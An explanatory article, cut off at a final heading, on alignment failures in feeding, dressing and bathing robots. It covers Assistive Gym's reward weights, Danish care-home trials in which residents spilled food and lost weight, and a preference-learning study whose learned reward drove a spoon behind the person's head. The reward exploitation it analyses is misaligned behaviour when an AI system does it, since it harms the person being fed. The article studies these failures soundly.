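# Alignment failures in robot-assisted feeding, dressing and personal care

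## What these robots do and how their aims can be wrong

A physically assistive robot helps a disabled person by moving objects to, on or around their body. It is usually a jointed arm on a table, a wheelchair or a wheeled base, with a fork, spoon, cup or washcloth at the end. Its tasks come from what care workers and statisticians call activities of daily living. *Americans With Disabilities* (Brault, 2012) lists these as eating, dressing, bathing, using the toilet, getting in and out of bed and getting around the home.

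Feeding robots scoop or spear food and carry it to the mouth. Dressing robots pull a sleeve up an arm, and washing robots wipe a limb while the person lies in bed. Grooming robots do smaller jobs, such as brushing hair, shaving, or scratching an itch that the person cannot reach. Several companies sell feeding arms, but Bhattacharjee, Cabrera and colleagues (2019) noted in *A Community-Centered Design Framework for Robot-Assisted Feeding Systems* that none had won wide acceptance. All these kinds of robot are still rare in homes despite decades of research, according to the University of Washington thesis *Towards In-Home Deployments of Physically Assistive Robots* (2025).

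Many people might use one of these robots. The Census Bureau's table *Prevalence of Specific Measures of Disability Among Individuals 15 Years and Older* shows that in 2010 about 1.8 million Americans in that age group had difficulty eating, and 1.0 million of them needed help. It also shows that 2.8 million needed help dressing and 3.5 million needed help bathing. The next report in the same series, *Americans With Disabilities* (Taylor, 2018), puts the number of adults needing help in 2014 at 947,000 for eating, 5.0 million for dressing and 6.3 million for bathing. The bureau had redesigned the survey and switched from visits to telephone calls, so the two years' figures cannot be used to show a trend. Both surveys also leave out nursing homes, where people with greater needs are more likely to live.

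Newer figures cover assisted living and similar homes, which had about a million residents on a given day in 2022. Melekin, Sengupta and Caffrey (2024), in *Residential Care Community Resident Characteristics*, found that 75% of them needed assistance with bathing, 60% with dressing and 28% with eating, counting supervision and assistive devices as well as hands-on help. Eating is the least common of the three needs in all these figures, but it is the one that arises several times a day.

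### One bite, step by step

A mouthful takes a person a few seconds and very little thought. For a robot it breaks down roughly like this:

1. The person, or the software, chooses the next piece of food.
2. The robot picks it up with a fork or spoon. Engineers call this bite acquisition.
3. The arm carries the food to a staging point, a waiting position short of the face.
4. The robot waits for a sign that the person is ready, such as a tap on a screen or a nod.
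5. A camera finds the mouth and the arm moves the food towards it. This begins the bite transfer.
6. The fork stops just outside the lips, so that the person can lean in and take the food, or it goes into the mouth.
7. The person closes their lips on the food and the arm withdraws the fork.

Almost every step involves a choice that the person eating should make. *WAFFLE* (2025), a study of using wearable sensors to estimate when someone wants the next bite, included two people who ate with the robot at home. One, a 47-year-old man with a spinal cord injury in the neck, has limited head and neck movement and needs the food placed inside his mouth. The other, a 48-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis, prefers the fork to stop outside her mouth, so a robot that always followed her preference would leave the man unable to reach his food.

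### Objective, reward and policy

A robot's objective is what somebody built or trained it to achieve. Engineers may write the objective, a program may learn it from data, or the user may set it. In the fifth step, when the robot moves a spoon of yoghurt towards a person's face, the objective might be to get the yoghurt into the mouth without getting any on the skin or making hard contact.

A reward is one way to write down an objective. It is a number that the software calculates from moment to moment, and training adjusts the robot's behaviour to make the total as large as possible. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. For example, if the spoon is 12 centimetres from the lips and the head has just turned slightly left, the policy determines how far each joint of the arm should turn.

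*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) introduced a free simulator in which virtual robots practise six tasks on virtual people: feeding, drinking, dressing, bed bathing, scratching an itch, and lifting an arm back onto a bed. Several later studies of assistive robots build on it. In the feeding task, the reward rises as the spoon nears the mouth and as food goes in, and it falls when food spills or the robot moves too fast or pushes the person. The policy receives the robot arm's joint angles, the spoon's position, the forces on the spoon and the position of the person's head, and it outputs a small change for each joint ten times a second. After 50,000 practice runs of twenty seconds each, the best of four robots succeeded in 88% of feeding trials with a person who held still.

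### Two causes of food on the cheek

An alignment failure happens when the robot carries out its objective but the result is not what the person wants or would accept. If the objective is suitable but the robot cannot carry it out, that is a capability failure.

A feeding robot might leave yoghurt on a person's cheek because of a capability failure or an alignment failure. If the camera placed the mouth three centimetres too far to the left, the robot had the right objective but missed, which is a capability failure. It is an alignment failure if the engineers rewarded spoonfuls per minute and gave no weight to a clean face, so that training produced a policy that keeps pushing the spoon forward when the head turns away. The result is the same in both cases, and the person may be unable to tell which failure caused it.

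A better camera fixes the first robot, but the second needs a different objective. Better hardware might make the second robot worse, since it would pursue spoonfuls per minute more effectively. A rough test for a wrong objective is whether the cheek would still get dirty if the robot kept the same objective but had perfect sensing and control.

The test does not settle every case. In Assistive Gym's arm-lifting task, the robot has a scooping tool and must raise an arm that hangs off the bed. Erickson and colleagues found that the policies often lifted the arm with the tool's thin edge, which put high pressure on the limb. The reward already included a penalty for pressure, and the policies scored very badly, with the best robot succeeding in only 8% of trials. Training had failed to find a way of lifting the arm that would have scored better, so by the definitions this is a capability failure.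 But a person had also picked the size of that penalty, and a much heavier one might have produced a robot that left the arm alone. Whether that would have been better depends on whether the person in the bed would rather have a sore arm or a dangling one, and the simulation included no real person who could be asked.

### Where a wrong aim comes from

An engineer can write the wrong objective. Assistive Gym shows how much there is to get wrong, because its developers tried harder than most to include the person's comfort. The software rewards the robot for doing the task and subtracts the penalties that apply to that task, each multiplied by a weight. These penalties stand for "human preferences".

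| What costs the robot points | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving the tool fast | 0.25 |
| Force on the body away from the target | 0.01 |
| Force above 10 newtons near the target | 0.05 |
| Spilling food or water on the person | 1.0 |
| Food or water entering the mouth at high speed | 1.0 |
| Force from clothing on the body | 0.01 |
| High pressure from large tools | 0.01 |

Ten newtons is about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of sugar. The penalties are in different units, so the table does not mean that a spill is a hundred times as bad as a shove. But the weights do determine how much extra force is worth applying to avoid a given amount of spilling, and this trade-off is the same for every simulated person. Someone whose skin bruises easily would presumably choose a different one. The list also has no entry for whether the person has finished chewing, so the robot is not penalized for bringing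 the spoon too early.

A program can infer the wrong objective from data. In preference learning, people compare two or more examples of a robot's behaviour and mark the better one, and a program then fits a reward that gives the preferred examples higher scores. Nobody has to set the reward's weights by hand, but several different rewards may fit the same judgements. If every preferred clip shows a slow spoon that comes from the front and ends in the mouth, the viewers may have liked the slowness, the direction or the food arriving, and nobody can tell which from the clips alone. A robot trained on the wrong guess will look fine in situations like the clips but may behave strangely elsewhere.

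Finally, a robot with a sound objective can still misread what the user is asking for. In an earlier stage of the *WAFFLE* research, people accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths while the spoon was still on its way, when they meant it to carry on. Robots can also misread settings. A user who chooses "slower" may want a gentler approach to the face or a longer pause between mouthfuls, and a robot that changes only the approach will fail the user who wanted a longer pause.

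### Who decides what counts as a failure

In practice, researchers usually decide what counts as success. *Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) describes the thresholds used in Assistive Gym. Feeding succeeds if at least 75% of the food reaches the mouth, and a bed bath succeeds if the robot wipes away at least 30% of a set of markers spread along one arm. These thresholds let researchers compare programs, and a low bar is reasonable for early research, but few people would consider themselves washed if the robot had missed 70% of the arm.

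Muravyov and Cila (2026), in *Designing with Fallibility*, argue that this is a general habit in research on robot failure. Designers interpret what went wrong, while users supply the data, often as gaze, laughter or head movements that the researchers then classify. In one of their examples, an experiment on how the severity of a robot's failures affects people's opinion of the robot, the experimenters dropped four participants because they could not be sure these people had noticed the failure. This is ordinary practice, but it means the researchers had decided what counted as a failure before anyone met the robot. Muravyov and Cila conclude that no single definition of robotic success is valid for everyone. Their review is openly interpretive and covers all sorts of robots, so it is better evidence of how researchers think than of how often disabled users disagree with them.

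People can disagree about what a feeding robot should do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed a shared meal in an assisted-living community with five residents and their five caregivers, and surveyed fifteen experts such as occupational therapists. They wrote that earlier developers had considered a feeding robot functional if it could pick up food and deliver it. But some experts wanted a small, quiet machine that would not draw attention, and some participants suggested it should remind people to drink or to eat more slowly. A therapist might consider that reminder good care while the person eating finds it insufferable. A robot can also fail socially, for instance by interrupting a conversation.

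Under the definition of alignment failure given above, the person whose body is involved judges whether the robot is aligned. The words "would accept" allow the therapist some influence, since a person may agree to a limit on eating speed that they would never have asked for. But a robot that the user cannot stand counts as an alignment failure even if it meets its own success threshold.

### Overseeing a machine in contact with the body

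A person who dislikes what a machine is doing can usually step back, shout or press a button, but all of these are harder during physical care. Somebody who cannot turn their head cannot avoid a spoon. One of the five residents in the study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a speech impairment and answered questions on a tablet, and most people struggle to speak clearly with a fork in their mouth. To press a button, a person must be able to reach it, and the robot may be holding that arm. Two participants still asked for an emergency stop, and designers do fit stop buttons and force limits.

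When a robot is told to stop, the safe response might be to freeze, back out, let go or finish the movement, depending on the moment. Freezing does no harm when a spoon is thirty centimetres from the face, but a fork that halts between the teeth leaves metal in the mouth of somebody who may be about to cough. If a dressing robot halts with an arm half in a sleeve, the limb is left hanging in the cloth, perhaps at a painful angle, and the person may be unable to pull it out. "Stop" is therefore another instruction that a robot can follow literally and get wrong. A similar problem can arise over a longer period. One expert worried that a breakdown could strand people who had come to depend on the robot.

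### What the simulated people leave out

These risks are why robots practise in simulation. Assistive Gym's virtual people come in a male and a female model, both of average size, with 40 joints. The simulator gives each one a tremor, weak muscles or a reduced range of movement, but in the basic tests they hold still. They don't chew, cough or change their minds. Their food and water are small spheres. Their clothing is a hospital gown, and the dressing task consists of pulling one sleeve up the left arm, with no buttons to fasten. Even that much cloth is slow to simulate, and training a dressing policy took about six days, compared with two hours for scratching. Real fabric also snags and stretches in ways that a simulation only approximates.

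Erickson and colleagues also trained simulated people who could move to help the robot, which is more realistic because real people often lean in or lift an elbow. Average success rose by 30.4 percentage points over the five tasks they compared, with dressing going from 26% to 89% and bathing from 24% to 81%. But the simulated person and the robot learned from the same reward, so the person's wishes could not differ from the objective the engineers had written for the robot. High scores in this setting therefore provide evidence about capability but very little about alignment.

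Simulations can also mislead about capability. In the *Assistive VR Gym* study, Erickson and colleagues used virtual-reality headsets to put eight people into the simulation, where robots assisted them using policies from the simulator. One robot moved away from the person during the bed baths, and another steered its arm behind the wheelchair in the scratching task. Bathing success was 0%, and participants rated their agreement that the bathing robot had successfully assisted them at an average of 1.2 out of 7.

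The main causes were that the simulated people had fixed heights and never bent at the waist. The researchers varied torso height and waist angle, left the reward unchanged and trained new policies, which participants rated significantly higher for success, comfort and safety. Bathing success stayed at 0%, although the robots came much closer to earning a positive reward. The new policies scored about the same as the old ones on simulated people, so the simulation results had shown neither the fault nor the improvement. The eight volunteers were able-bodied and aged 19 to 24, and no physical robot touched them.

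## Feeding machines in care homes

Inventors built the first feeding machines in the 1970s and 1980s, and companies began selling table-top models in the 1990s. *Kiri-Spoon* (Keely, Franco and colleagues, 2025) lists six commercial machines: the Winsford Feeder, My Spoon, the Neater Eater, Bestic, Meal Buddy and Obi. Only the Neater Eater and the Obi are still on sale, and neither is widely used. Keely and colleagues say this is partly because the machines have trouble picking up food, spill it on the way and adapt poorly to the person eating. Studies in Danish care institutions found the same faults, and also found that residents, carers and ministries wanted different things from the same machine.

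### How a fixed motion works

The Obi is a small jointed arm that holds a spoon and serves food from four bowls. It has two switches, positioned to suit whatever movement the user can make. One switch changes the bowl. The other makes the spoon dip into the chosen bowl along a preprogrammed path, then carry the food to the user's mouth. The arm cannot spear food, so it can only serve food that will sit on a spoon.

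The Swedish-made Bestic also moves a spoon between a plate and the mouth. Mossfeldt Nickelsen and Abildgaard (2022), in *The Entwinement of Policy, Design and Care Scripts*, traced its history from its design to its use at meals. The project began in 2004, when an engineer who needed a job met a wealthy economist with post-polio syndrome who had wanted a machine to help him eat for years. Their first version had five buttons for direction and speed. Many potential users could not manage these, so the designers switched to a single button with preset programmes. Before the first meal, an expert sets the machine's position and how far the arm swings out. According to the engineer, nobody needs to adjust it after that.

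The single button let more people use the machine but also moved decisions from the person eating to whoever set up the arm. A preset path works only if the user sits in the same place at every meal, stays upright and can bring their lips to the spoon. A switch works only if the user has a movement they can make reliably and do not make for other reasons.

The machine's objective is, in effect, to complete the path when someone presses the button, although no reward or training is involved. If the spoon comes up empty, the machine has still met that objective, which makes the empty spoon an alignment failure.

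### What the authorities were counting

Danish officials classify feeding robots as "welfare technology", a Scandinavian term for devices that support elderly and disabled people and their carers. *Imagining and tinkering with assistive robotics in care for the disabled* (Mossfeldt Nickelsen, 2019) describes how politicians, managers and the media saw digital technology as a chance to remake the welfare state.

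A project that ran from January 2011 to May 2012 tested a manual and an electric Neater Eater with 36 disabled people. Robohub's *Eating robots improve quality of life and save resources* (2012) reports the results of the Danish Technological Institute's evaluation. The institute estimated that a machine saved 16 minutes and 44 seconds of staff time per meal. At that rate, the manual model typically paid for itself in 95 days and the electric one in 206, and national use would save 317 person-years of work a year. The institute also reported gains in independence and quality of life, but Robohub gives no figures for them.

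In *Criteria of implementing feeding assistance robots in disability care*, Mossfeldt Nickelsen (2013) followed four residents of one institution for ten months, apparently in the same project. Feeding a resident by hand there could take a carer half an hour, three times a day. The finance ministry's Welfare Fund paid for the project and would only support work that could document staff savings. The social affairs ministry wanted better service and working conditions, while the carers talked about dignity and respect.

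The residents' wishes are harder to determine because three of the four could not speak. The fourth talked at length about how hard it was to get food onto the spoon and about wanting to eat alone. All four had agreed to let Mossfeldt Nickelsen watch their meals, but the carers and the local project manager refused to allow further observation and offered to take photographs and keep logbooks instead. Most of the evidence therefore comes from staff, and Mossfeldt Nickelsen declined to treat them as speaking for the residents.

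### Tina and Annika

Tina, who was 25 and had cerebral palsy, did well with the robot. She worked it with two buttons strapped to her thighs. The left one moved the spoon up and down, and the right one turned the plate to bring more food under it. She used a pointing stick on her head to choose between the programmes for hot and cold meals. She took the robot to her parents' home at weekends and had applied for a battery so that she could eat with guests in her own apartment.

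The carers were pleased too. They had sometimes fed two residents at once, which they considered disgraceful, but now they fed one at a time during the day. One carer did Tina's accounts while Tina ate. But the carers did not get to keep the time they saved. They reported that the institution was admitting residents with heavier needs, and they blamed the municipality's wish to get as much care as possible for its money.

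Annika was 45 and had been in a traffic accident as a child. She could say "yes" and "no", but a carer warned that she might say yes and mean no. Before the trial, a carer had placed a spoon in her hand and lifted the hand to her mouth, which gave her some sense of feeding herself. She lost that sense when the robot fed her instead. She operated it by pressing a button on her wheelchair's headrest, behind her right ear, and each press moved the spoon from the plate to her mouth and back. She could not reach a second button, so a carer had to sit beside her throughout the meal and turn the plate.

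Annika liked to look around the dining room, where eight people usually ate together. Whenever she turned her head to the right, her ear pressed the button and the spoon started moving, often with nothing on it. Carers had always fed her from the right, but now they had to sit on her left so that she wouldn't trigger the machine by looking at them. When Mossfeldt Nickelsen sat on her right during one lunch, Annika triggered it the same way. Much of the food ended up on Annika's face, her lap and the floor.

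The robot followed its instructions, but its designers had treated a button press as a request for food, and for Annika it often meant that she was interested in somebody. The carers also thought she did not understand when to press, so a better switch might not have been enough.

### Weight loss

Three of the four residents lost weight after starting with the robots, including Annika, who lost seven or eight kilograms. The carers had recorded the spilled food in a notebook and told visiting project staff that the meals were disrespectful, but the trial went on. Nobody was sure whether Annika needed more practice, the robot needed adjusting or a carer had done something wrong. The project also needed data to win more funding, and suitable users were hard to find. Annika had started in May and came off the robot in September, after the carers could cite the weight loss recorded on her chart.

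Food that falls on the floor is one likely cause. The carers suspected that another was residents missing having someone with them while they ate. Some residents had begun to seek company at other times, and one asked a carer to come to their room for a chat after dinner. With four residents and no comparison group, the study cannot separate these causes or rule out illness. It does show a gap in what the authorities were counting, since minutes of staff time don't measure how much food a resident swallows.

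Mossfeldt Nickelsen prepared to present the weight loss at a conference. Other institutions thinking of buying a robot would presumably have wanted to know about it, but the social affairs ministry expressed strong reservations. It worried that such talks would encourage what it saw as the wrong attitudes among carers and managers.

Product safety rules are also a poor fit for this kind of harm. The first edition of ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, published in 2014, calls for manufacturers to identify hazards, remove them by design where possible, add protective measures for those that remain and warn users about any leftover risk. But it does not apply to medical devices, and Keely and colleagues describe the Obi as one. A resident can also lose eight kilograms over a summer without any single meal being dangerous, so someone has to keep weighing them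 to notice the loss.

### Lunch with staff, dinner alone

Between 2014 and 2018 Denmark rolled out feeding robots nationally as one of four priority technologies. The association of Danish municipalities announced in 2018 that its members had achieved the planned savings. It had persuaded every municipality to buy feeding robots, but suitable users were hard to recruit, and the campaign ended.

Mossfeldt Nickelsen and Abildgaard's study of the Bestic dates from that year. It draws on twelve interviews and nine hours of observation, including three meals eaten by Tonni, a 27-year-old man with cerebral palsy. At lunch in his activity centre, Tonni started the robot with his left elbow. The spoon pushed chicken and rice off the plate onto the table. A carer, Nete, put the food back and moved the robot. Then the arm swung out too far and the spoon pressed into Tonni's cheek while he bent his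 neck and tried to bite the food. Nete moved the robot again.

The engineer had said this adjustment would be unnecessary. Nete could make it because she was sitting nearby, eating her own lunch and meeting with two colleagues. One of them, June, liked the robot because feeding another person by hand can be exhausting. The other, Helge, said the robot made little difference to the staff.

It made more difference to Tonni. The carers joked that he preferred eating with June to eating with the robot, the robot to Nete, and anyone to Helge. When he ate with June, he talked to her and took longer over the meal. He could use the robot to avoid Helge, and he could also "forget" to bring it, as he did on the day of the third observed meal. The ranking is the carers' own and was given as a joke, but it describes how Tonni used the robot to choose who came close to him, a use that no savings target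 covered.

Tonni liked to eat alone in his room in the evenings with a film on. The designers had wanted a small, quiet robot that would blend in at a shared table, and had fitted two small motors to keep the noise down. They had not planned for someone who wanted to eat elsewhere. A carer had to take the joystick off Tonni's wheelchair to make room for the eating surface. He used it to open his door, work his phone and control the film, so with the robot in place he could control only the spoon.

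Tonni was also afraid of choking, because he would have no way to call for help while the carers were busy in the kitchen and dining room. To eat safely alone, he needed help within reach as well as a way to get food to his mouth, and the robot's arrival had meant that a carer no longer sat with him. A call button that he could press with his elbow might have helped him more than a better robot arm. The robot did let him eat where he wanted, and the Hong Kong Council of Social Service's *Exhibition Products* page promoted the Bestic for meals in "private spaces" as well as in groups.

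### Why Tanja's robot never came back

Tanja, another Bestic user, stopped using the robot after five months. To get her close enough to the table, carers had to remove her wheelchair's footrests before each meal and put them back afterwards. Without the footrests she struggled to keep her balance, which using the robot requires. An occupational therapist drew templates showing exactly where she should sit. Tanja then developed neck pain, probably from straining to hold the position. One day the robot fell and broke. The home sent it to Sweden for repair, and Tanja went back to eating with the carers.

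The staff decided not to resume using the robot. Tanja's contact person said that Tanja had sat by herself at the end of the table with the robot, and seemed to rejoin the group once it was gone. Mossfeldt Nickelsen and Abildgaard suspected that Tanja was not so keen to give it up, but they could not be sure because she had difficulty expressing herself. She had eaten well with the robot at her activity centre.

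The carers in the two homes believed that people who live together should eat together. This was a reasonable aim and may well have been right for Tanja, but it was the staff's aim, and it conflicted with Tonni's plainly stated wish to eat in his room. Activity centre staff had less trouble with the robots because their job was to run activities, and using a robot at lunch left more time for music.

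Bestic's chief executive and engineer both said that carers needed more training, and the chief executive thought that users sometimes needed to be more assertive in asking for the device. Training might well have prevented Tonni from getting the spoon in his cheek. Asking users to be more assertive is less promising, because some of them can barely speak.

### Residents compare two spoons

The Danish residents had little say in the design of their robots. Keely and colleagues involved users more directly when they took an Obi to The Virginia Home, a community for adults with physical disabilities. They wanted to know whether a new utensil, the Kiri-Spoon, suited people better than the Obi's ordinary spoon.

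The Kiri-Spoon's bowl is a flat oval of soft plastic with parallel slits across it. A small motor pulls one end, and the sheet buckles into a deeper bowl that closes around the food. The motor releases the sheet at the person's mouth, and it flattens back into something like a normal spoon. The design is meant to hold slippery food on the way to the mouth without making it hard to eat.

Five residents, all men who depended on a carer at meals, took part across two sessions. Each session had four participants, and three men attended both. Three of the five described themselves as quadriplegic, and the other two had limited arm movement or arm spasms. In the first session, residents tried an early version of the utensil with a rigid metal hoop around the bowl. The hoop was uncomfortable in the mouth, and they wanted something flexible so that they could move the utensil and the food around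 while eating. Residents and therapists also found one of the plastics "too stiff". The researchers changed to a softer plastic and a bendable wire hoop with a soft coating.

In the second session, each resident ate cereal, macaroni cheese and canned oranges with both the Kiri-Spoon and an ordinary spoon, taking four scoops of each food with each utensil. Both utensils picked up cereal every time, and the Kiri-Spoon did slightly better with the oranges and macaroni. On seven-point scales, the residents rated the Kiri-Spoon almost as comfortable as the ordinary spoon and more effective at picking up and holding food.

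Two people preferred the Kiri-Spoon and two preferred the ordinary one. Those who liked the Kiri-Spoon said it held food more securely. The others gave no particular reason and said there was "nothing worse" about it. Four people are too few for a statistical test, as Keely and colleagues acknowledge, and the session was far too short to show which spoon anyone would want after a month of use.

A later experiment with 16 non-disabled adults, who used a larger robot arm, suggests a possible reason for the split. On average they found ordinary forks and spoons more comfortable, but ten of them preferred the Kiri-Spoon because it was better at picking up food. One who disagreed liked that an ordinary utensil stayed still in the mouth. People evidently weigh comfort against spills differently, and a home could keep both utensils.

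### Whose dignity

Critics of care robots have long argued that these machines take away from a person's dignity, but engineers often assume that a feeding robot adds to it. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), for example, introduces the technology as a way to eat "independently and with dignity".

In 2006 Robert and Linda Sparrow argued that almost every task in the care of older people also meets social and emotional needs, which a robot cannot meet. They thought that even a robot that did a practical job well would probably leave people with less human contact, because care providers under financial pressure would use it to cut staff. A related fear is objectification, meaning that a machine handles a person as an object to be moved or filled. Amanda Sharkey was less hostile to robots in 2014. She proposed judging them by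 their effect on what people are able to do and be, so a robot might add to an older person's dignity by opening up some activities and damage it by closing off others.

Bestic's chief executive rejected the idea that human care is ethical and machine care is not. She told Mossfeldt Nickelsen and Abildgaard that the person who comes to help may be a stranger, or may do things in a way the resident dislikes. She had a product to sell, but her argument does not depend on it. The economist who started the Bestic project wanted such a machine for his own meals, and Tonni preferred it to two of his three carers. People can also be objectified when humans feed them. Before the robots arrived, carers in Tina's institution were feeding two people at once.

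Much of the disagreement depends on what the robot replaces. A robot is worse than an unhurried meal with June, and Tonni ranked it that way, but it was better than a rushed meal with someone he didn't like. The Sparrows' prediction about money holds up fairly well in the Danish studies, where the funder insisted on staff savings and carers saw the time they had gained go to new residents with heavier needs. Their argument is a reason to protect staffing when a robot arrives, but it does not show that any particular person should go without one.

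*Applying ”designerly framing” to understand assisted feeding as social aesthetic bodily experiences* (Ljungblad, 2023) treats eating as a social, physical and aesthetic experience. The study involved five people with arm or hand impairments and long experience of help with eating, four of whom had also used a robotic eating aid. It combined seven interview sessions in people's homes with a functional analysis of the meal and a workshop at a design agency. On this view of eating, a resident could reasonably object to a robot that never spilled anything, for instance because nobody talked to them during the meal.

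Tonni's dinners get a mixed result on Sharkey's test. The robot let him eat in private, but it also took away his control of his door and his film, and left him afraid of choking. A carer within earshot would have solved most of these problems. The staff said they could take responsibility for his eating alone only if four of them were on duty, and they had just learned that they could not count on having four in future.

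## A learned reward that moved the spoon behind the head

The feeding machines in the Danish homes repeated a programmed path, and a resident who disliked it could do little except wait for a carer to move the robot. Preference learning might suit such residents better, because picking the better of two clips takes no engineering knowledge and very little speech.

Tien, He and colleagues tested this method on simulated robots, including the feeding and itch-scratching robots of Assistive Gym, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (preprint 2022, ICLR 2023). The learned rewards predicted nearly all the preferences correctly, but robots trained on them did the tasks badly. In the feeding task, the arm carried the spoon past the person's mouth and behind the head.

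### From choices to a reward

Tien and colleagues used a standard formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every clip has a total reward, added up from moment to moment, and that a viewer will probably pick the clip with the higher total. If A and B are the totals of two clips, then

P(viewer picks B) = exp(B) / (exp(A) + exp(B))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x.

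Suppose the reward is minus the spoon's final distance from the mouth, in centimetres. Clip A ends 3 cm short of the mouth and scores −3, and clip B ends 1 cm short and scores −1. Since exp(−3) is 0.050 and exp(−1) is 0.368, the viewer picks B with probability 0.368 / 0.418, or 88%. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 99 and 101 would also give 88%.

In practice nobody knows the reward, so the program has to infer it from the viewer's choices. It starts with a neural network that gives each clip an arbitrary score. If the viewer picked B but the network scores A two points higher, the formula gives the viewer's choice only a 12% chance. The program adjusts the network to raise that probability, and does the same for all the other comparisons. Researchers check the result by holding back some comparisons and counting how often the network gives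 the preferred clip the higher score.

### 52,326 comparisons without a viewer

Tien and colleagues treated Assistive Gym's reward for each task as the true reward. They trained an expert policy on it and recorded 324 runs in which the robot made anywhere from none to all of its moves at random. They then paired every run with every other, which gave 52,326 comparisons, and labeled the run with the higher true reward in each pair as the better one.

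A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one. They used reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries out actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. Each policy trained for a million steps, and the results are averages over three repetitions.

| | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|
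| Learned reward's accuracy on held-back comparisons | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Success after training on the learned reward | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success after training on the true reward | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on it | 277 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward's score for the policy trained on the true reward | 124 | 10.3 |

The last two rows show that the fault lay in the learned reward, not in a failure of reinforcement learning to find good behaviour. Under the learned reward, the policy that fed people well scored 124 and the worse policy scored 277. A sound reward would have scored the better policy higher. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for cases where a learned reward does well on held-back comparisons but leads to poor behaviour when a robot trains on it. This is an alignment failure because a robot with perfect sensing and control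 would still take the spoon behind the head.

### Why the spoon kept going

The network received the spoon's position relative to the mouth as signed numbers, one for each axis. Let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, so that d is negative when the spoon is past the mouth. A sensible reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth and falls on both sides. The reward −d is identical in front of the mouth but keeps rising as the spoon moves past it.

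| Position of the spoon | d | Reward −\|d\| | Reward −d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | −10 | +10 |

When the spoon is in front of the mouth, d and |d| are equal, so the rewards −d and −|d| give every approach the same score and every comparison the same Bradley-Terry probability. More data on frontal approaches would therefore not separate them. A single comparison between a spoon at the mouth and one 10 cm behind it would distinguish them, because −|d| scores the spoon at the mouth ten points higher than the other and −d scores it ten points lower.

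Successful runs approach from the front, and few of the recorded runs, if any, went behind the head. The comparisons held back for testing came from the same kind of runs, so they had the same gap. If 2% of them had depended on what happened behind the mouth, a network could have got all of those wrong and still scored 98%.

Reinforcement learning then searched for the highest score anywhere the arm could reach. Under −d, a spoon held at the mouth scores zero, while one held 10 cm behind it scores 10 points at every step, or 1,000 over a hundred steps, and moving it further back scores more. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains more generally that a reward model can predict well on its training data, but a policy trained to maximize it may move to behaviour that was rare or absent in those data, where the predictions are no longer reliable.

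The real network had 40 inputs and was more complicated than −d. Tien and colleagues calculated how its output changed with each input during a run. For almost the whole run, moving the spoon further back would have increased the reward, whereas a sound reward would have risen as the spoon neared the mouth and fallen once it went past. The policy still fed the person in 60.3% of trials, presumably because the spoon passed close enough to the mouth to deliver food.

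The scratching robot's learned reward had the same error with signed distance, and it also favoured turning two of the arm's joints. The robot held the tool near the itch and swung the last section of the arm in a circle. Under the true reward, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the right place, has moved far enough since the last touch and stays below a force limit. The network's inputs contained enough information to identify a scratch, but it did not learn to do so. Performance improved sharply once the researchers added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened.

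### What made the error worse, and what helped

Irrelevant inputs generally lowered performance. In a third task, where a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, Tien and colleagues removed inputs such as joint speeds, and performance rose almost steadily with the number removed. Removing inputs did not help the feeding robot, because its network had misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which a feeding reward needs.

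Mistakes in the labels also made the policies much worse, even though accuracy on held-back comparisons stayed high. The researchers tested this by simulating viewers who sometimes picked the worse clip, paid more attention to the end of a clip, or skipped pairs in which both clips were bad. In one test, the simulated viewer mislabelled fewer than 3% of comparisons, and adding more comparisons with about the same error rate seemed to make the policy worse. Real users would probably make mistakes more often.

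The researchers also hid from the reward network how many pieces of food had reached the mouth or the floor. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and it succeeded in 4.0% of trials. A policy with the same restricted view succeeded in 99.0% when it trained on the true reward, so the program needed the missing information to learn a good reward, even though the policy could feed without it. The same problem could arise with real users, who may prefer one clip to another because of something no camera can detect, such as a sore tooth.

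With the food visible again, the learned reward in this test led to 97.3% success. The paper does not explain why this is so much higher than the 60.3% in the main experiment. A larger network may be the reason, since feeding with all 52,326 comparisons was the only case in which larger networks steadily helped. If so, enough data and a large enough network could largely fix the feeding error, though neither fixed the scratching robot.

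More data had a similar effect. Feeding success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326, while scratching success never rose above 1.3%.

The derivation suggests that a better remedy is to let the robot go behind the head and then ask about it. Tien and colleagues tried this by taking ten runs from the latest policy, comparing them with each other and with the older runs, and updating the reward and the policy. They repeated the process fifty times, but performance stayed poor. They describe this as a preliminary exploration, and ten runs at a time may have been too few to outweigh the original data. They also tried penalizing the robot for behaving differently from the recorded runs, but this made matters worse, apparently because the robot could exploit the penalty too.

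### No viewer and no eater

No human chose between the clips, and the robot fed no real person. Assistive Gym's developers defined the simulated person's preferences, so the experiment cannot show how often real users' choices would lead to this error. In the main experiment, the labels were perfectly consistent and far more numerous than any user would provide. Watching both clips in all 52,326 pairs, at twenty seconds a clip, would take about 580 hours.

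In other ways the test was harsher than real life. A real feeding robot would have a forbidden zone around the head and a force threshold, which should keep the spoon from going behind anyone's head. These safeguards would not correct the reward, so a robot trained on −d would still get more reward by pushing further back, and might press the spoon into the mouth until the force threshold stopped it.

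A spoon behind the head is easy to spot, and an engineer would fix it the same day. A learned reward that favored approaches from the left when the person wanted slow ones would be harder to notice, because the robot would still feed the person successfully from that side while annoying them for months.

### Showing people the missing case

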